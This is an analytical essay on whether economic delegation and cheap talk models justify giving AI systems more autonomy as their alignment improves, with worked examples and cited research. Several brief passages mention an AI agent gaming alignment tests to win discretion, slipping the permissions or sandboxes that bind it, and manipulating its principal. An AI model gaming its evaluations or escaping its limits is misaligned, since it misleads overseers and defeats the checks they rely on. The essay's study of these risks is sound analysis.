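# Whether cheap talk and delegation models justify scaling AI autonomy with alignment

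## What the models describe and what is claimed from them

Economists and political scientists use cheap talk and delegation models to study a common situation in which one person has the power to decide something and another knows more about it but would like a somewhat different outcome. Legislators are in this position with government agencies, chief executives with their division heads, and judges with juries.

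Cheap talk and delegation models describe a decision-maker who relies on a better-informed expert with somewhat different aims. Users of AI systems are now in this position too. A system that writes code or manages an inbox often has information that its user lacks, and its training may have left it inclined to act slightly differently from how the user would choose. The user can take its advice and decide for herself, let it act within limits, or let it act freely. A common result in the models is that an expert whose aims are closer to the decision-maker's should get more freedom, and some people argue that AI systems should likewise get more autonomy as their aims get closer to their users'. How far the models support this argument depends on exactly what it claims and on some assumptions that are easy to overlook.

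### The running example

The *principal* is the party whose interests count in the model and who decides how much authority to give. The *agent* is the better informed party, which advises or acts. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply both terms to AI and count any system as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals.

Suppose the right action is a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, such as the share of a budget that should go to a repair. Only the agent sees θ, so θ is its *private information*. If the action is a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent loses (a − θ − b)², so it prefers to spend θ + b, where b is its *bias*. If b = 0.1 and the repair should get 0.4 of the budget, the agent would prefer to spend 0.5. In these models, *alignment* means only that b is small.

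*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces the set-up to Bengt Holmström's 1984 model of delegation and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents, where θ might be a flaw in a program and the action might be the choice of a patch.

A principal who ignores the agent does best to spend half the budget every time, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she instead lets an agent with bias b spend whatever it likes, she loses b² every time. When b is 0.1, that loss is only 0.01, so the benefit of the agent's knowledge far outweighs the harm from its bias. At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.09, and she would do better alone. Most of the theory is about arrangements between ignoring the agent and giving it full discretion.

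In *cheap talk*, the agent sends a message about θ, and the principal then chooses the action herself. Sending the message does not directly affect payoffs, the message binds nobody, and no third party can verify it. Suppose the principal takes every report at face value. An agent that sees 0.4 then does best to report 0.5. A principal who expects this will subtract 0.1 from whatever she hears, so the agent does best to report 0.6, and so on. These adjustments stop only when each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's and their beliefs are consistent with those strategies. Such a pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*, and in this example only coarse messages, such as "low" and "high", are possible in equilibrium.

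Under *delegation*, the agent chooses the action itself from a set that the principal has announced in advance. The size of that set is the agent's *discretion*, which corresponds to an AI system's autonomy. The simplest restriction is a *cap*, such as a rule that the agent may spend at most 0.8. When applying the model to AI, Bergemann's group interprets the cap as a limit on spending, tool use or authorization.

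Permitted sets can also have gaps. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a judge who tells a jury to convict on a charge only if it agrees that the defendant committed that offense, which rules out manslaughter as a compromise between murder and acquittal. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give conditions under which an interval without gaps is best, and show that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In their model the principal cannot promise payments that depend on what the agent does, so she can influence the agent only through her choice of permitted set.

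Anesi and Seidmann observe that delegation is equivalent to a cheap talk game in which the principal moves first and commits to a response to every possible message. A principal who delegates therefore gives up the option of second-guessing the agent after hearing its message.

### What b stands for when the agent is an AI system

Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of "wants" when the agent is software. On the literal reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. On the metaphorical reading, they are shorthand for stable behavior. If the system's choices are coherent enough, an observer can describe them as if they maximized something. On the normative reading, preferences are a benchmark that strong systems should approach as they compete in markets. The algebra is the same for all three. But Bergemann and colleagues concede that measured preferences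 can change with the prompt, so b may have to describe a system together with its instructions.

The source of b also differs between the economists' usual problem and AI development. Korinek and Balwit point out that in the usual problem, an employer takes the worker's goals as given and looks for incentives that will make the worker serve the employer's goals. An AI developer helps shape the AI system's goals, so it makes sense to speak of reducing b by better training, and of extending the system's autonomy as the training succeeds.

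The size of the bias b depends on whose goals it is measured against. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. One of their cases is a recommendation model that maximizes engagement on a social network, as its operator intended, but makes political polarization much worse. For this system, b is near zero when measured from the operator's ideal but large when measured from society's. An operator might sensibly give the system wide discretion, while a regulator applying the same theory would restrict it tightly.

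### Three versions of the claim

The *proportionality claim* is that an AI system should get more discretion the better aligned it is. People can mean quite different things by this.

The weak version is that, other things equal, more alignment warrants no less discretion. This is nearly a restatement of the *ally principle*, the result that a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to her own, and it holds in the running example. The wording is "no less" rather than "more" because discretion can stay the same as alignment increases. When Anesi and Seidmann replace the continuum of values for θ with a finite number of evenly spaced ones, a small change in bias typically leaves discretion unchanged. A slightly larger bias leads the principal to remove the highest action from the list only at certain critical levels. Discretion therefore changes in steps, which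 is consistent with the weak version but not with strict proportionality.

The strong version is that alignment should determine the amount of discretion. In the running example, the best cap depends on b alone because everything else is held fixed: the spread of θ, the agent's perfect view of it, and the shape of the losses. The example therefore seems to support the strong version, but even a small change to it makes other quantities matter. Bergemann and colleagues write, "A better-aligned technology receives more discretion," but in their model the best cap depends on both the average bias that a training method produces and how unsure the designer remains about that bias. Two methods with the same average can therefore warrant different caps. The strong version claims much more than the weak one and does not follow from it.

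The policy version is a recommendation to raise autonomy as measured alignment improves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes close to it in Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The document describes a system of checks in which AI agency is "incrementally expanded the more trust is established", and in it Anthropic promises to aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

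Trust in that document involves more than a small b. Anthropic bases it on insight into a system's intentions and abilities, gained through direct checks or a track record, and wants the autonomy it extends to depend on the type of situation and the level of risk. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build mass-casualty weapons, apply in every context. Anthropic also accepts that it may be restricting a model whose values are good, because it cannot yet verify them. In the example's terms, the cap depends on the principal's estimate of b, which can stay high even when b is zero.

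### Why a theorem about b is not yet a rule for deployment

A result of the form "the cap rises as b falls" compares separate problems. For example, a principal facing an agent with b = 0.1 has a best cap of 0.9, while a different principal facing an agent with b = 0.2 has a best cap of 0.8. In this comparison, no agent becomes better aligned over time, and nobody measures anything.

A deployment rule has to depend on something people can observe. Suppose evaluators estimate an agent's bias, b, at 0.1 when it is really 0.3. A developer who follows the theorem will set the cap at 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7. The theorem still holds, but the developer has applied it to the wrong number. Nor does the theorem provide a way to estimate the size of the error, since b is known exactly in the model's example.

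The comparison also covers agents that differ in b alone, but a system that scores better on alignment is often a new system, which may know more and be able to do more than the one it replaces. Granting discretion for good scores also gives an agent that would benefit from discretion a reason to obtain good scores by whatever means it has. A test result might therefore change in response to how the principal uses it, whereas the model's b does not.

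If its conditions hold, the theorem can support giving AI systems more autonomy as they become more aligned. It does not establish how to measure alignment, when to extend autonomy, or how large a safety margin to keep.

### What the example takes for granted

Some features of the example are in plain view, such as the squared losses. Other assumptions are easier to miss, and the dispute over AI is mostly about these:

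- The bias is one number, and the principal knows it. Anesi and Seidmann make both loss functions common knowledge, as is standard. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this unrealistic for AI. A system might lean one way on some tasks and the other way on others. Or it might be one of the two types in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), where the AI either wants to help the person relying on it or wants to hurt them, and that person does not know which.
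- The principal knows what the possible actions are. They all lie on a single line, so she can write down a cap without overlooking anything. An AI system may have options that never occurred to her. Herrmann and colleagues use the word *reach* for the acts available to an agent, and give sophisticated manipulation as an example of an act that an AI system might have and a human lack.
- Both sides play equilibrium strategies. Each reasons correctly about the other. Herrmann's group, whose own model also relies on ideally rational parties, grants that neural networks may have preferences that run in circles or shift with context. Ideal reasoning would not settle everything anyway, because cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing, alongside any better ones.
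- The permitted set binds. An agent that would like to spend 0.95 under a cap of 0.8 spends 0.8. For software this amounts to assuming that permissions and sandboxes hold up against the system inside them.
- The principal can withhold authority next time. Strictly there is no next time, since the example contains one decision, and Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their richer framework is static as well. But anyone who applies the result again, to the next task or the next model, supposes that the principal comes to each decision with all her authority still in hand.

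Economists make such assumptions to isolate the effect of b. Dropping some of them matters more than dropping others. The principal can still choose a cap when b is uncertain, though a different one, but if the cap does not bind the agent, her choice has no effect on what it does.

### Three positions

On one view, the models are a sound guide, and developers should grant an AI discretion in proportion to its alignment, with allowances for what they do not know about its bias. The AI version of the running example is the closest thing to a formal statement of this view, and Anthropic's constitution takes a related approach in practice.

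A rival view is that developers should decide task by task whether to delegate, with alignment as one consideration among several. Herrmann and colleagues weigh an agent's alignment together with its accuracy and reach. They point out that people routinely delegate to agents whose aims differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence outweighs the difference. They argue that trusting an agent with whatever problem arises requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating a particular kind of problem can be reasonable even when the agent is considerably misaligned. This view is compatible with the weak version of the proportionality claim but not with the strong one.

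The remaining position is that the models stop applying when the agent is far more capable than its principal. The principal in the example does not know θ, but she knows its range, what every action would mean and what she stands to lose, and she can enforce the limit she sets. If the gap in ability is wide enough, she may have none of this knowledge or control. A defender of this position accepts the theorems, and could even grant that a smaller b is always better, but holds that b no longer determines the outcome of a given grant of authority. The principal therefore could not work out how much authority to grant by estimating b more precisely.

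## The case for granting discretion in proportion to alignment

The principal in the running example could use the agent's knowledge without giving up any authority, by asking for advice and making every decision herself. A case for discretion therefore has to explain why advice is not good enough and why a less biased agent should get more freedom. Both points have short proofs in the running example, and together they are the best theoretical support for the proportionality claim.

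### What a biased agent's advice is worth

As the running example showed, full honesty is not an equilibrium when the agent has any bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in every equilibrium, the agent divides the range of θ into intervals and in effect reports only which interval θ lies in. The original proof contained some incorrect statements, but the theorem is sound, and *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a correct proof.

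Interval reports remain credible because they rule out small exaggerations. An agent that sees that θ is 0.4 can no longer report 0.5 to raise the principal's action slightly. It can only exaggerate by claiming that θ lies in a different interval, which would change her action by a large amount, often more than the agent wants.

With two messages, the agent sends "low" when θ is below a boundary t and "high" when it is above. A principal who hears "low" knows only that θ is between 0 and t, so her best action is the midpoint, t/2. After "high", her best action is (1 + t)/2. An agent that sees exactly θ = t must be indifferent between the messages, or an agent slightly to one side of t would want to switch. It wants her to spend t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between her two actions, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b. For b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the principal spends 0.15 after "low" and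 0.65 after "high".

If the repair should get 0.4 of the budget, the agent says "high" and the principal spends 0.65, even though the agent only wants 0.5. The principal would do much better to let the agent spend 0.5, which would cut her loss from 0.0625 to 0.01.

The same reasoning works with more intervals. Suppose the interval below a boundary t has length k and the one above it length m. Their midpoints are t − k/2 and t + m/2, and the point halfway between those is t + (m − k)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives m = k + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The advice is most precise when θ is low, since an agent that always wants to spend more is more believable when it recommends spending little.

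If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Two intervals need b below 1/4, three need b below 1/12, and four need b below 1/24. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the same thresholds as 1/(2N(N + 1)), the bias at which the agent can no longer sustain N + 1 intervals. If b is 1/4 or more, the agent can't tell the principal anything useful, so the principal spends half the budget every time, even if the agent knows θ perfectly.

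To find the principal's average loss, note that if she knows only that θ is in an interval of length ℓ, her average loss there is ℓ²/12. The chance that θ falls in that interval is ℓ. Her total loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, a formula that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses as a benchmark for the advice of language models. The lengths average 1/N and are 4b apart, so the sum comes to

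1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss from having unequal intervals. For b = 0.1 and N = 2, the intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and her total loss is 0.031.

This calculation favors advice because it assumes that the players use as many intervals as their interests allow. They could also end up in an equilibrium with fewer intervals, or in one where the messages convey no information. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they have to choose before the agent sees θ. If they coordinate on it, the principal gains as their preferences become more similar, so alignment is valuable even to a principal who never delegates.

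### Why deciding beats advising

In 2002, the economist Wouter Dessein compared this kind of advice with letting the adviser decide. He concluded, according to *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, that delegation beats cheap talk whenever informative cheap talk is possible.

In the running example, full delegation gives the principal a loss of b². Advice with two intervals gives a loss of 1/48 + b², which is worse by 1/48 whatever the bias. With three or more intervals, the second term of the formula is at least 8b²/3, which is more than b². So for any b below 1/4, where the agent can say something useful, the principal does better to let it decide. Full delegation is also better than ignoring the agent for slightly larger biases, up to about 0.289, where b² reaches 1/12, the loss from ignoring the agent.

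The principal loses more from her suspicion of the agent than from the bias she is guarding against. When the agent decides for itself, its choice always differs from her ideal by b, but it uses everything it knows. If it only advised her, it would have to withhold most of that knowledge to be believed.

The difference is most striking when the bias is small. At b = 0.01, the best advice reveals only which of seven intervals contains the true state. The loss from this advice is about 0.0033, or 33 times the 0.0001 loss from full delegation. For small biases in general, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves that loss but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

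However, the absolute advantage of delegation over advice also shrinks as b falls. Delegating reduces the principal's expected loss by 0.021 at b = 0.1, but by only 0.0032 at b = 0.01. At b = 0 the agent can be completely honest, so the principal gains nothing by delegating. Any reason to prefer a perfectly aligned agent's decisions to its advice must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as the time it takes the principal to listen and decide.

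Dessein may be comparing delegation with a particularly poor form of advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agent speaks once and the principal hears exactly what it says. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that advice can improve if some messages go astray. It describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which one player can send the other a carrier pigeon, which arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two possible situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows what the situation is, but if it doesn't, he cannot tell whether it got lost or never set out. With perfectly reliable messages, the two players could not communicate at all.

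Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, found the limit of what such methods can achieve. They consider a neutral mediator who listens to the agent and then makes a recommendation that the principal can reject. The best mediator adds some randomness to the recommendations, which makes the agent willing to reveal more by weakening the link between its reports and what the principal does. With this mediator, the principal loses b(1 − b)/3, where b is the agent's bias. For biases up to 1/8, she can do equally well without a mediator if she and the agent talk for two rounds.

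Mediation helps only a little when the bias is small. At b = 0.1, it reduces the loss from 0.031 to 0.030, while full delegation loses only 0.010. Full delegation beats even the best mediated advice for every bias below 1/4, but does worse above that. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows a related reversal. For some range of misalignment, a minister does better by hearing a junior official through a senior official with the opposite bias than by delegating. So Dessein's conclusion holds up well for closely aligned agents, but for agents with a moderate bias it depends on the form of advice.

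### The best cap

Full delegation is also crude. The principal knows that the agent always wants to spend too much, so she can cap its spending. Holmström introduced this kind of limited delegation.

Suppose she allows any spending up to c. The agent spends θ + b whenever that is below the cap, and otherwise spends exactly c. Moving the cap a little affects only the cases in which it binds, which are those with θ above c − b. For those cases taken together, the best single action is their midpoint, (1 + c − b)/2. The cap is in the right place when it equals that midpoint, which gives

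c = 1 − b.

With this cap, the agent overspends by b when θ is below 1 − 2b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the average loss. When θ is higher, the agent spends the full cap, which is the midpoint of the remaining interval from 1 − 2b to 1, and this contributes (2b)³/12. The average loss is therefore b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to 1/2.

Goltsman and colleagues show that a cap of 1 − b is the best rule for the principal in the running example. They consider every rule that a binding arbitrator could follow, including rules that leave gaps in the permitted set or discourage high spending by making its outcome random. Randomness can persuade the agent to accept a lower action on average, but the principal loses more from the randomness than she gains from the lower action.

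The table shows the principal's average loss under each arrangement. Ignoring the agent always loses 0.083.

| Bias | Best cap | One-shot advice | Mediated advice | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
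| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The best cap on spending is 1 − b, so it falls one for one as the bias b rises. The range of actions the agent uses shrinks twice as fast, because the agent never wants to spend less than b and may not spend more than 1 − b. At b = 0.5, the agent always wants to spend at least half the budget and may spend at most half, so it spends exactly half whatever it sees, which the principal could do without it.

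Capped delegation is also the only arrangement in the table that is never worse than any of the others. At b = 0.3, handing over the decision completely is worse than ignoring the agent, and one-shot advice is useless, but a cap of 0.7 still removes about a third of the loss. A principal who somewhat distrusts an AI agent therefore doesn't have to choose between giving it full discretion and giving it none.

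The agent also does better under capped delegation. With b = 0.1, its average loss under advice is the principal's 0.031 plus b², or 0.041, compared with about 0.003 under the best cap. Both parties would therefore choose capped delegation over advice.

These results establish the weak version of the proportionality claim for the running example, and slightly more, because every reduction in bias raises the best cap when b is below 1/2. Alonso and Matouschek's result on intervals shows that part of this holds for more general preferences.

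### The ally principle in legislatures

Political scientists reached the same conclusion by studying who gets authority in government. In the standard spatial models of delegation, a boss and her possible agents each have an ideal policy, and the boss does best to delegate to the agent whose ideal policy is closest to hers. This is called the ally principle. Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz examined it in a 2004 article and found assumptions under which it fails.

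The best known evidence comes from the US Congress. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran treat Congress as a principal that can either write a policy's details itself, relying on its committees, or leave them to a better informed executive agency. For major laws from 1947 to 1992, they estimated the agency's discretion from the share of provisions that delegated authority and the procedural constraints attached. They then compared periods in which one party held both Congress and the presidency with periods of divided government. Because the president appoints the heads of most agencies, the bias between Congress and the agencies should be larger when government is divided. As the ally principle predicts, Congress gave agencies less discretion then.

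Congress's tendency to give agencies less discretion under divided government is useful evidence that real principals behave roughly as the models describe, but weaker evidence that they should. Divided government is only a stand-in for bias, and Congress may pass different kinds of laws in those periods, some of which would call for less discretion anyway. Even if legislators restrict agencies whose aims they distrust, they may be protecting their own party's influence rather than getting better decisions. An argument about what AI developers ought to do therefore has to rest mainly on the formal results.

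### Misalignment in decisions that use algorithms

The running example has a continuous action, but many real decisions are yes-or-no. Xu (2024) studies such decisions in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. An algorithm produces a prediction that everyone can see. The principal then either acts on it or passes the decision to an agent who has further private information and somewhat different preferences. Xu's agent is a human and the algorithm is a tool, so the roles differ from those in the AI version of the running example. But the proofs use only the agent's information and preferences, so they would also hold if the agent were software.

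One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. Cases that score above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the others. Xu supposes that the social worker has information the algorithm lacks, but investigates too rarely because investigating is a burden to him.

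The principal and the agent each have a cutoff, the probability of maltreatment above which they would investigate. Xu calls the range between the two cutoffs the disagreement interval. One agent is more misaligned than another if its disagreement interval is wider and contains the other's. Xu proves that greater misalignment never raises the principal's payoff from delegating, or her payoff when she chooses optimally between delegating and acting herself. In some cases it lowers both.

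Consider an example with made-up numbers. The principal wants to investigate whenever maltreatment is more likely than not, and the algorithm estimates its probability at 0.6. If she relies on the algorithm, she investigates and is right 60% of the time. The social worker has information that would move the probability to either 0.8 or 0.2. If he investigates only above a cutoff of 0.7, he investigates at 0.8, declines at 0.2, and is right 80% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.75 he makes the same decisions, so the extra misalignment does no harm. But with a cutoff of 0.85 he never investigates and is right only 40% of the time. The principal should then take the decision back, since she would be right 60% of the time.

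This example supports only the weak version of the proportionality claim, because the principal's payoff stays constant over a range of misalignment and then drops suddenly. Xu's condition for delegation to be strictly worthwhile has the same structure. The agent's information must be able to lead to two different decisions, both of which the principal would make if she knew what the agent knows. An agent whose preferences are quite different from hers can satisfy this condition if it knows enough.

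Xu also observes that if a principal would not delegate to an agent at a given prediction, she would not delegate to a more misaligned agent either. This is the ally principle for a decision that the principal either hands over or keeps. The result assumes, like the running example, that both sides know each other's preferences.

### From the theorems to AI systems

Korinek and Balwit apply parts of this reasoning to AI, arguing that successful delegation to an AI system requires both enough alignment and enough discretion. They say that economists usually neglect the need for discretion, although Max Weber had pointed it out by 1922. An agent may have better knowledge, greater abilities or more time than its principal, but it can use these only if it has some freedom to act. That freedom also allows a misaligned agent to do damage. This is an argument for the weak version, and Korinek and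 Balwit do not propose a formula that turns a level of alignment into a level of autonomy.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Dessein's result to companies that use commercial AI systems to support decisions. Park takes this result to mean that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. This too is the weak version, stated as a threshold. Park thinks the condition matters even when a manager formally makes the final decision, because a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can end up with much of the real authority.

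The most obvious reason to extend autonomy is that people forgo benefits by withholding it. In the running example, a principal who ignores an agent with b = 0.1 loses 0.083. Taking the agent's advice removes 63% of that loss, and delegating with the best cap would remove about 90%. These figures leave out the principal's time. Suppose a programmer has to read and approve each of several hundred small changes that an AI system proposes. She spends hours on approvals even if the system is so well aligned that its advice is almost perfectly honest. When the bias is small, very little information is lost, so the time spent on approvals is likely to be the main drawback of keeping an AI system in an advisory role.

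Tying discretion to alignment could also encourage developers to improve alignment. If customers gave AI systems no discretion and ignored their advice, they would not care whether a system's bias was 0.3 or 0.1. If they instead set the best cap for each level of bias, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut their average loss from 0.054 to 0.009, and they should be willing to pay for that improvement. Developers could then recover some of the cost of improving alignment by selling a more useful product.

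This argument depends on customers being able to tell how well a product is aligned with their own aims, because the market would reward better alignment only to the extent that they could detect it. Park gives reasons to doubt that they can. Vendors build value judgements into their systems during training, and the companies that buy the systems can neither inspect nor renegotiate those judgements. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, and found that the training made the model much less able to change its recommendation when the context justified doing so. A vendor could therefore reduce a system's bias relative to the vendor's own policies while increasing its bias relative to a customer's needs.

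Developers also don't have to decide now whether advanced AI systems should ever act freely. They can start with tight limits and relax them as evidence of alignment accumulates. Anthropic's constitution is the clearest statement of this policy from a laboratory, though it only describes what Anthropic intends to do, and Anthropic does not derive it from a delegation model.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, make a more conditional proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They want people's trust in an AI agent to match what it can really do, and the degree of oversight to vary with the task. Deleting a database or executing a trade calls for stricter controls than drafting an email, because those actions are hard to undo. Where the results of a task are hard to check, as in open-ended research, they say that the delegator needs either a highly trusted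 agent or expensive human oversight. They leave open whether people should ever permit full autonomy. Their proposal is compatible with the weak version, since greater trust widens the range of tasks an agent can take on. But it doesn't support the strong version, because trust in their sense is largely about capability, and two equally aligned agents could receive very different amounts of authority.

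The running example can show how much a principal could gain by raising the cap gradually. For an agent with b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. If a cautious principal starts with a cap of 0.5, her average loss is 0.046, compared with 0.083 if she ignored the agent. The loss falls to 0.027 at a cap of 0.6, 0.015 at 0.7, 0.010 at 0.8, and 0.009 at the best cap of 0.9.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few steps. This favors gradualism, because a principal who moves slowly still gets most of the gains early on. But it also weakens the argument from forgone benefits for granting more discretion after that. The argument is a strong reason to give a well-aligned system some discretion, but a much weaker reason to raise the cap from 0.8 to an ideal 0.9.

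The exact figures depend on the assumptions that all values of θ are equally likely and that losses grow with the square of the error. If the highest values of θ were emergencies in which underspending was ruinous, a cap slightly too low would do much more harm, and the last steps would be worth more.

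## The case for deciding task by task

Unlike the agents in the running example, real agents differ in accuracy, meaning how good their beliefs are, and in reach. Herrmann and colleagues argue that when these vary, the same system can deserve autonomy on one kind of task but not on another.

Many people already decide roughly task by task what to delegate to AI systems. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that users' willingness to delegate depends on the task, how risky it seems and how much control they keep. People may be especially reluctant to hand over morally consequential decisions. These findings describe how users behave, but working out whether they are right to do so requires a calculation.

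### A biased expert and a box

Herrmann's group gives the example of Alice, who must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she opens it, she gains or loses that amount. Otherwise she gets nothing. The three values average 2, so on her own she always opens the box.

Alice could instead let Bob decide. Bob first looks into a different box and learns one value that is not in hers. Suppose he wants exactly what Alice wants. If he rules out −5, he opens Alice's box, since both remaining values are good. If he rules out 3, he also opens it, because −5 and 8 average 1.5. If he rules out 8, he leaves it shut, because −5 and 3 average −1. Over the six equally likely combinations of contents and clue, Alice's payoffs total 14, so her expected payoff is 14/6, or about 2.33.

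In the example, however, Bob is biased. When he opens the box, he gets Alice's payoff plus a constant. The constant is equally likely to be +4 or −3, and Alice does not know which. With +4, he opens the box whatever he has learned, and she expects 2.00. With −3, he opens it only after ruling out −5, and she expects about 1.83. Delegating therefore gives her about 1.92 on average, less than the 2.00 she can expect from opening the box herself, so she should keep the decision.

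Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict, but their own figures support a narrower margin than they report. They score each party by the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones, so a lower score is better, and they report −0.92 for Bob and −2.00 for Alice. But Bob's gains in their state-by-state table add up to 43/12, not the printed 32/12, so his score should be −1.83, which is close to Alice's.

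Better information would reverse the verdict even if Bob's bias stayed the same. Suppose he could look inside Alice's own box before deciding whether to open it. With a bias of +4, he would open it if it held 3 or 8 but not −5, which is what Alice wants. With a bias of −3, he would open it for 8 and be indifferent about 3. Even if he never opened it for 3 in that case, Alice's expected payoff would be 19/6, or about 3.17, so she should delegate.

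Better alignment, however, may not raise Alice's payoff. With his original clue, Bob makes the same decisions as a perfectly aligned agent would, as long as his bias is between −1.5 and 1. Reducing his bias from 0.9 to zero would therefore not change Alice's payoff, though reducing it from 4 to 0.9 would.

### Delegating everything

A general-purpose assistant raises a harder question than Bob does, because it might face any decision. In what Herrmann and colleagues call *universal delegation*, a principal is willing to hand over every decision problem and never expects to do better by choosing an option herself.

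For an agent that shares the principal's values, the argument relies on a result that Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. Universal delegation is rational exactly when the principal *totally trusts* the agent. That is, if she learned that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she would also expect it to be at least t, for any quantity and any t. The agent does not have to be infallible. For example, if the principal thinks two possible states are equally likely, she would totally trust an agent that gives the true state a probability of 0.8 in one state and 0.9 in the other.

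Herrmann and colleagues then allow the agent's values to differ from the principal's. Suppose Alice, the principal, learns exactly what Bob, the agent, believes and values. Universal delegation is rational only if, whenever she would then strictly prefer one act to another, Bob has the same strict preference. This must hold for every version of Bob she considers possible. Their probability judgments also must not conflict. If Bob thinks rain is more likely than snow, for example, Alice must not think snow is more likely than rain once she knows his views.

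The proof uses any disagreement between Alice and Bob to construct a decision that Alice would rather not delegate. Suppose one possible type of Bob would choose act B where Alice, knowing his beliefs and values, would choose act A. The constructed decision has two options, one leading to A and the other to B if Bob is of that type, and both leading to the same result otherwise. The choice matters only when Bob would make the wrong one in Alice's view, so she expects to lose by delegating it. The proof mainly assumes that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and values, and that the set of possible acts is rich enough to include these options.

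An agent with even a tiny bias fails this test, because under the theorem every disagreement counts, however little is at stake. In the running example, an agent with b = 0.01 choosing between a rule that spends exactly θ and a rule that spends θ + 0.01 will always choose the second, although the principal would always prefer the first. Yet if she lets the same agent spend whatever it likes, she loses only 0.0001 on average.

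This also limits what the theorem shows about practice, since nobody faces every conceivable decision. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a principal who will only ever face bets on rain. Each bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and she thinks rain has a probability of 0.5. Her agent shares her values but is underconfident. It puts the probability at 0.6 when rain is certain and at 0.4 when rain is impossible. If x is 0.9, the agent turns down a bet that she would take if she knew what it believed. But she would also have turned it down on her own, and she does no worse by delegating, whatever the price. So she can delegate every bet on rain even though she would not agree with all of the agent's choices.

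A principal usually does not know in advance which decisions will come up, so Herrmann and colleagues also give a criterion for delegating in expectation. They assume that each decision is whether to accept a gamble, and that the principal can assign each gamble a probability. For herself and for the agent, she adds up the sizes of the gambles each would wrongly accept or reject, weighted by their probabilities. If both face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's total is no larger than her own.

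This total measures how far a decision-maker falls short of perfect choices. In the box example, perfect choices would earn Alice 44/12. She falls short by 20/12 on her own and by 21/12 if she delegates to Bob, which again favors keeping the decision. Under this criterion, an agent can be wrong, or even self-serving, on some problems as long as it makes up for this on others.

Governments face a similar problem when they hand work to expert agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may drift from their original goals. Administrative law has rules for when and what governments can delegate, and for the procedures that constrain agencies. Caputo proposes these rules as a starting point for deciding which AI governance tasks to give to AI systems.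 The rules could help a principal who cannot quantify an agent's bias or accuracy, but they only work if somebody can enforce them.

### What reach adds

Bob's better information helps Alice with a decision she already faces. An agent with more reach can also face decisions she would never encounter. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect with a second example, in which Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs. Each faces a random box from those within their reach, knows its possible payoffs, and opens it if the average payoff is at least zero.

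| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Decision | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Open | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Open | Bob only |

On her own, Alice expects 0.67, and if she delegates to Bob she expects 1.90. The whole difference comes from boxes 4 and 5.

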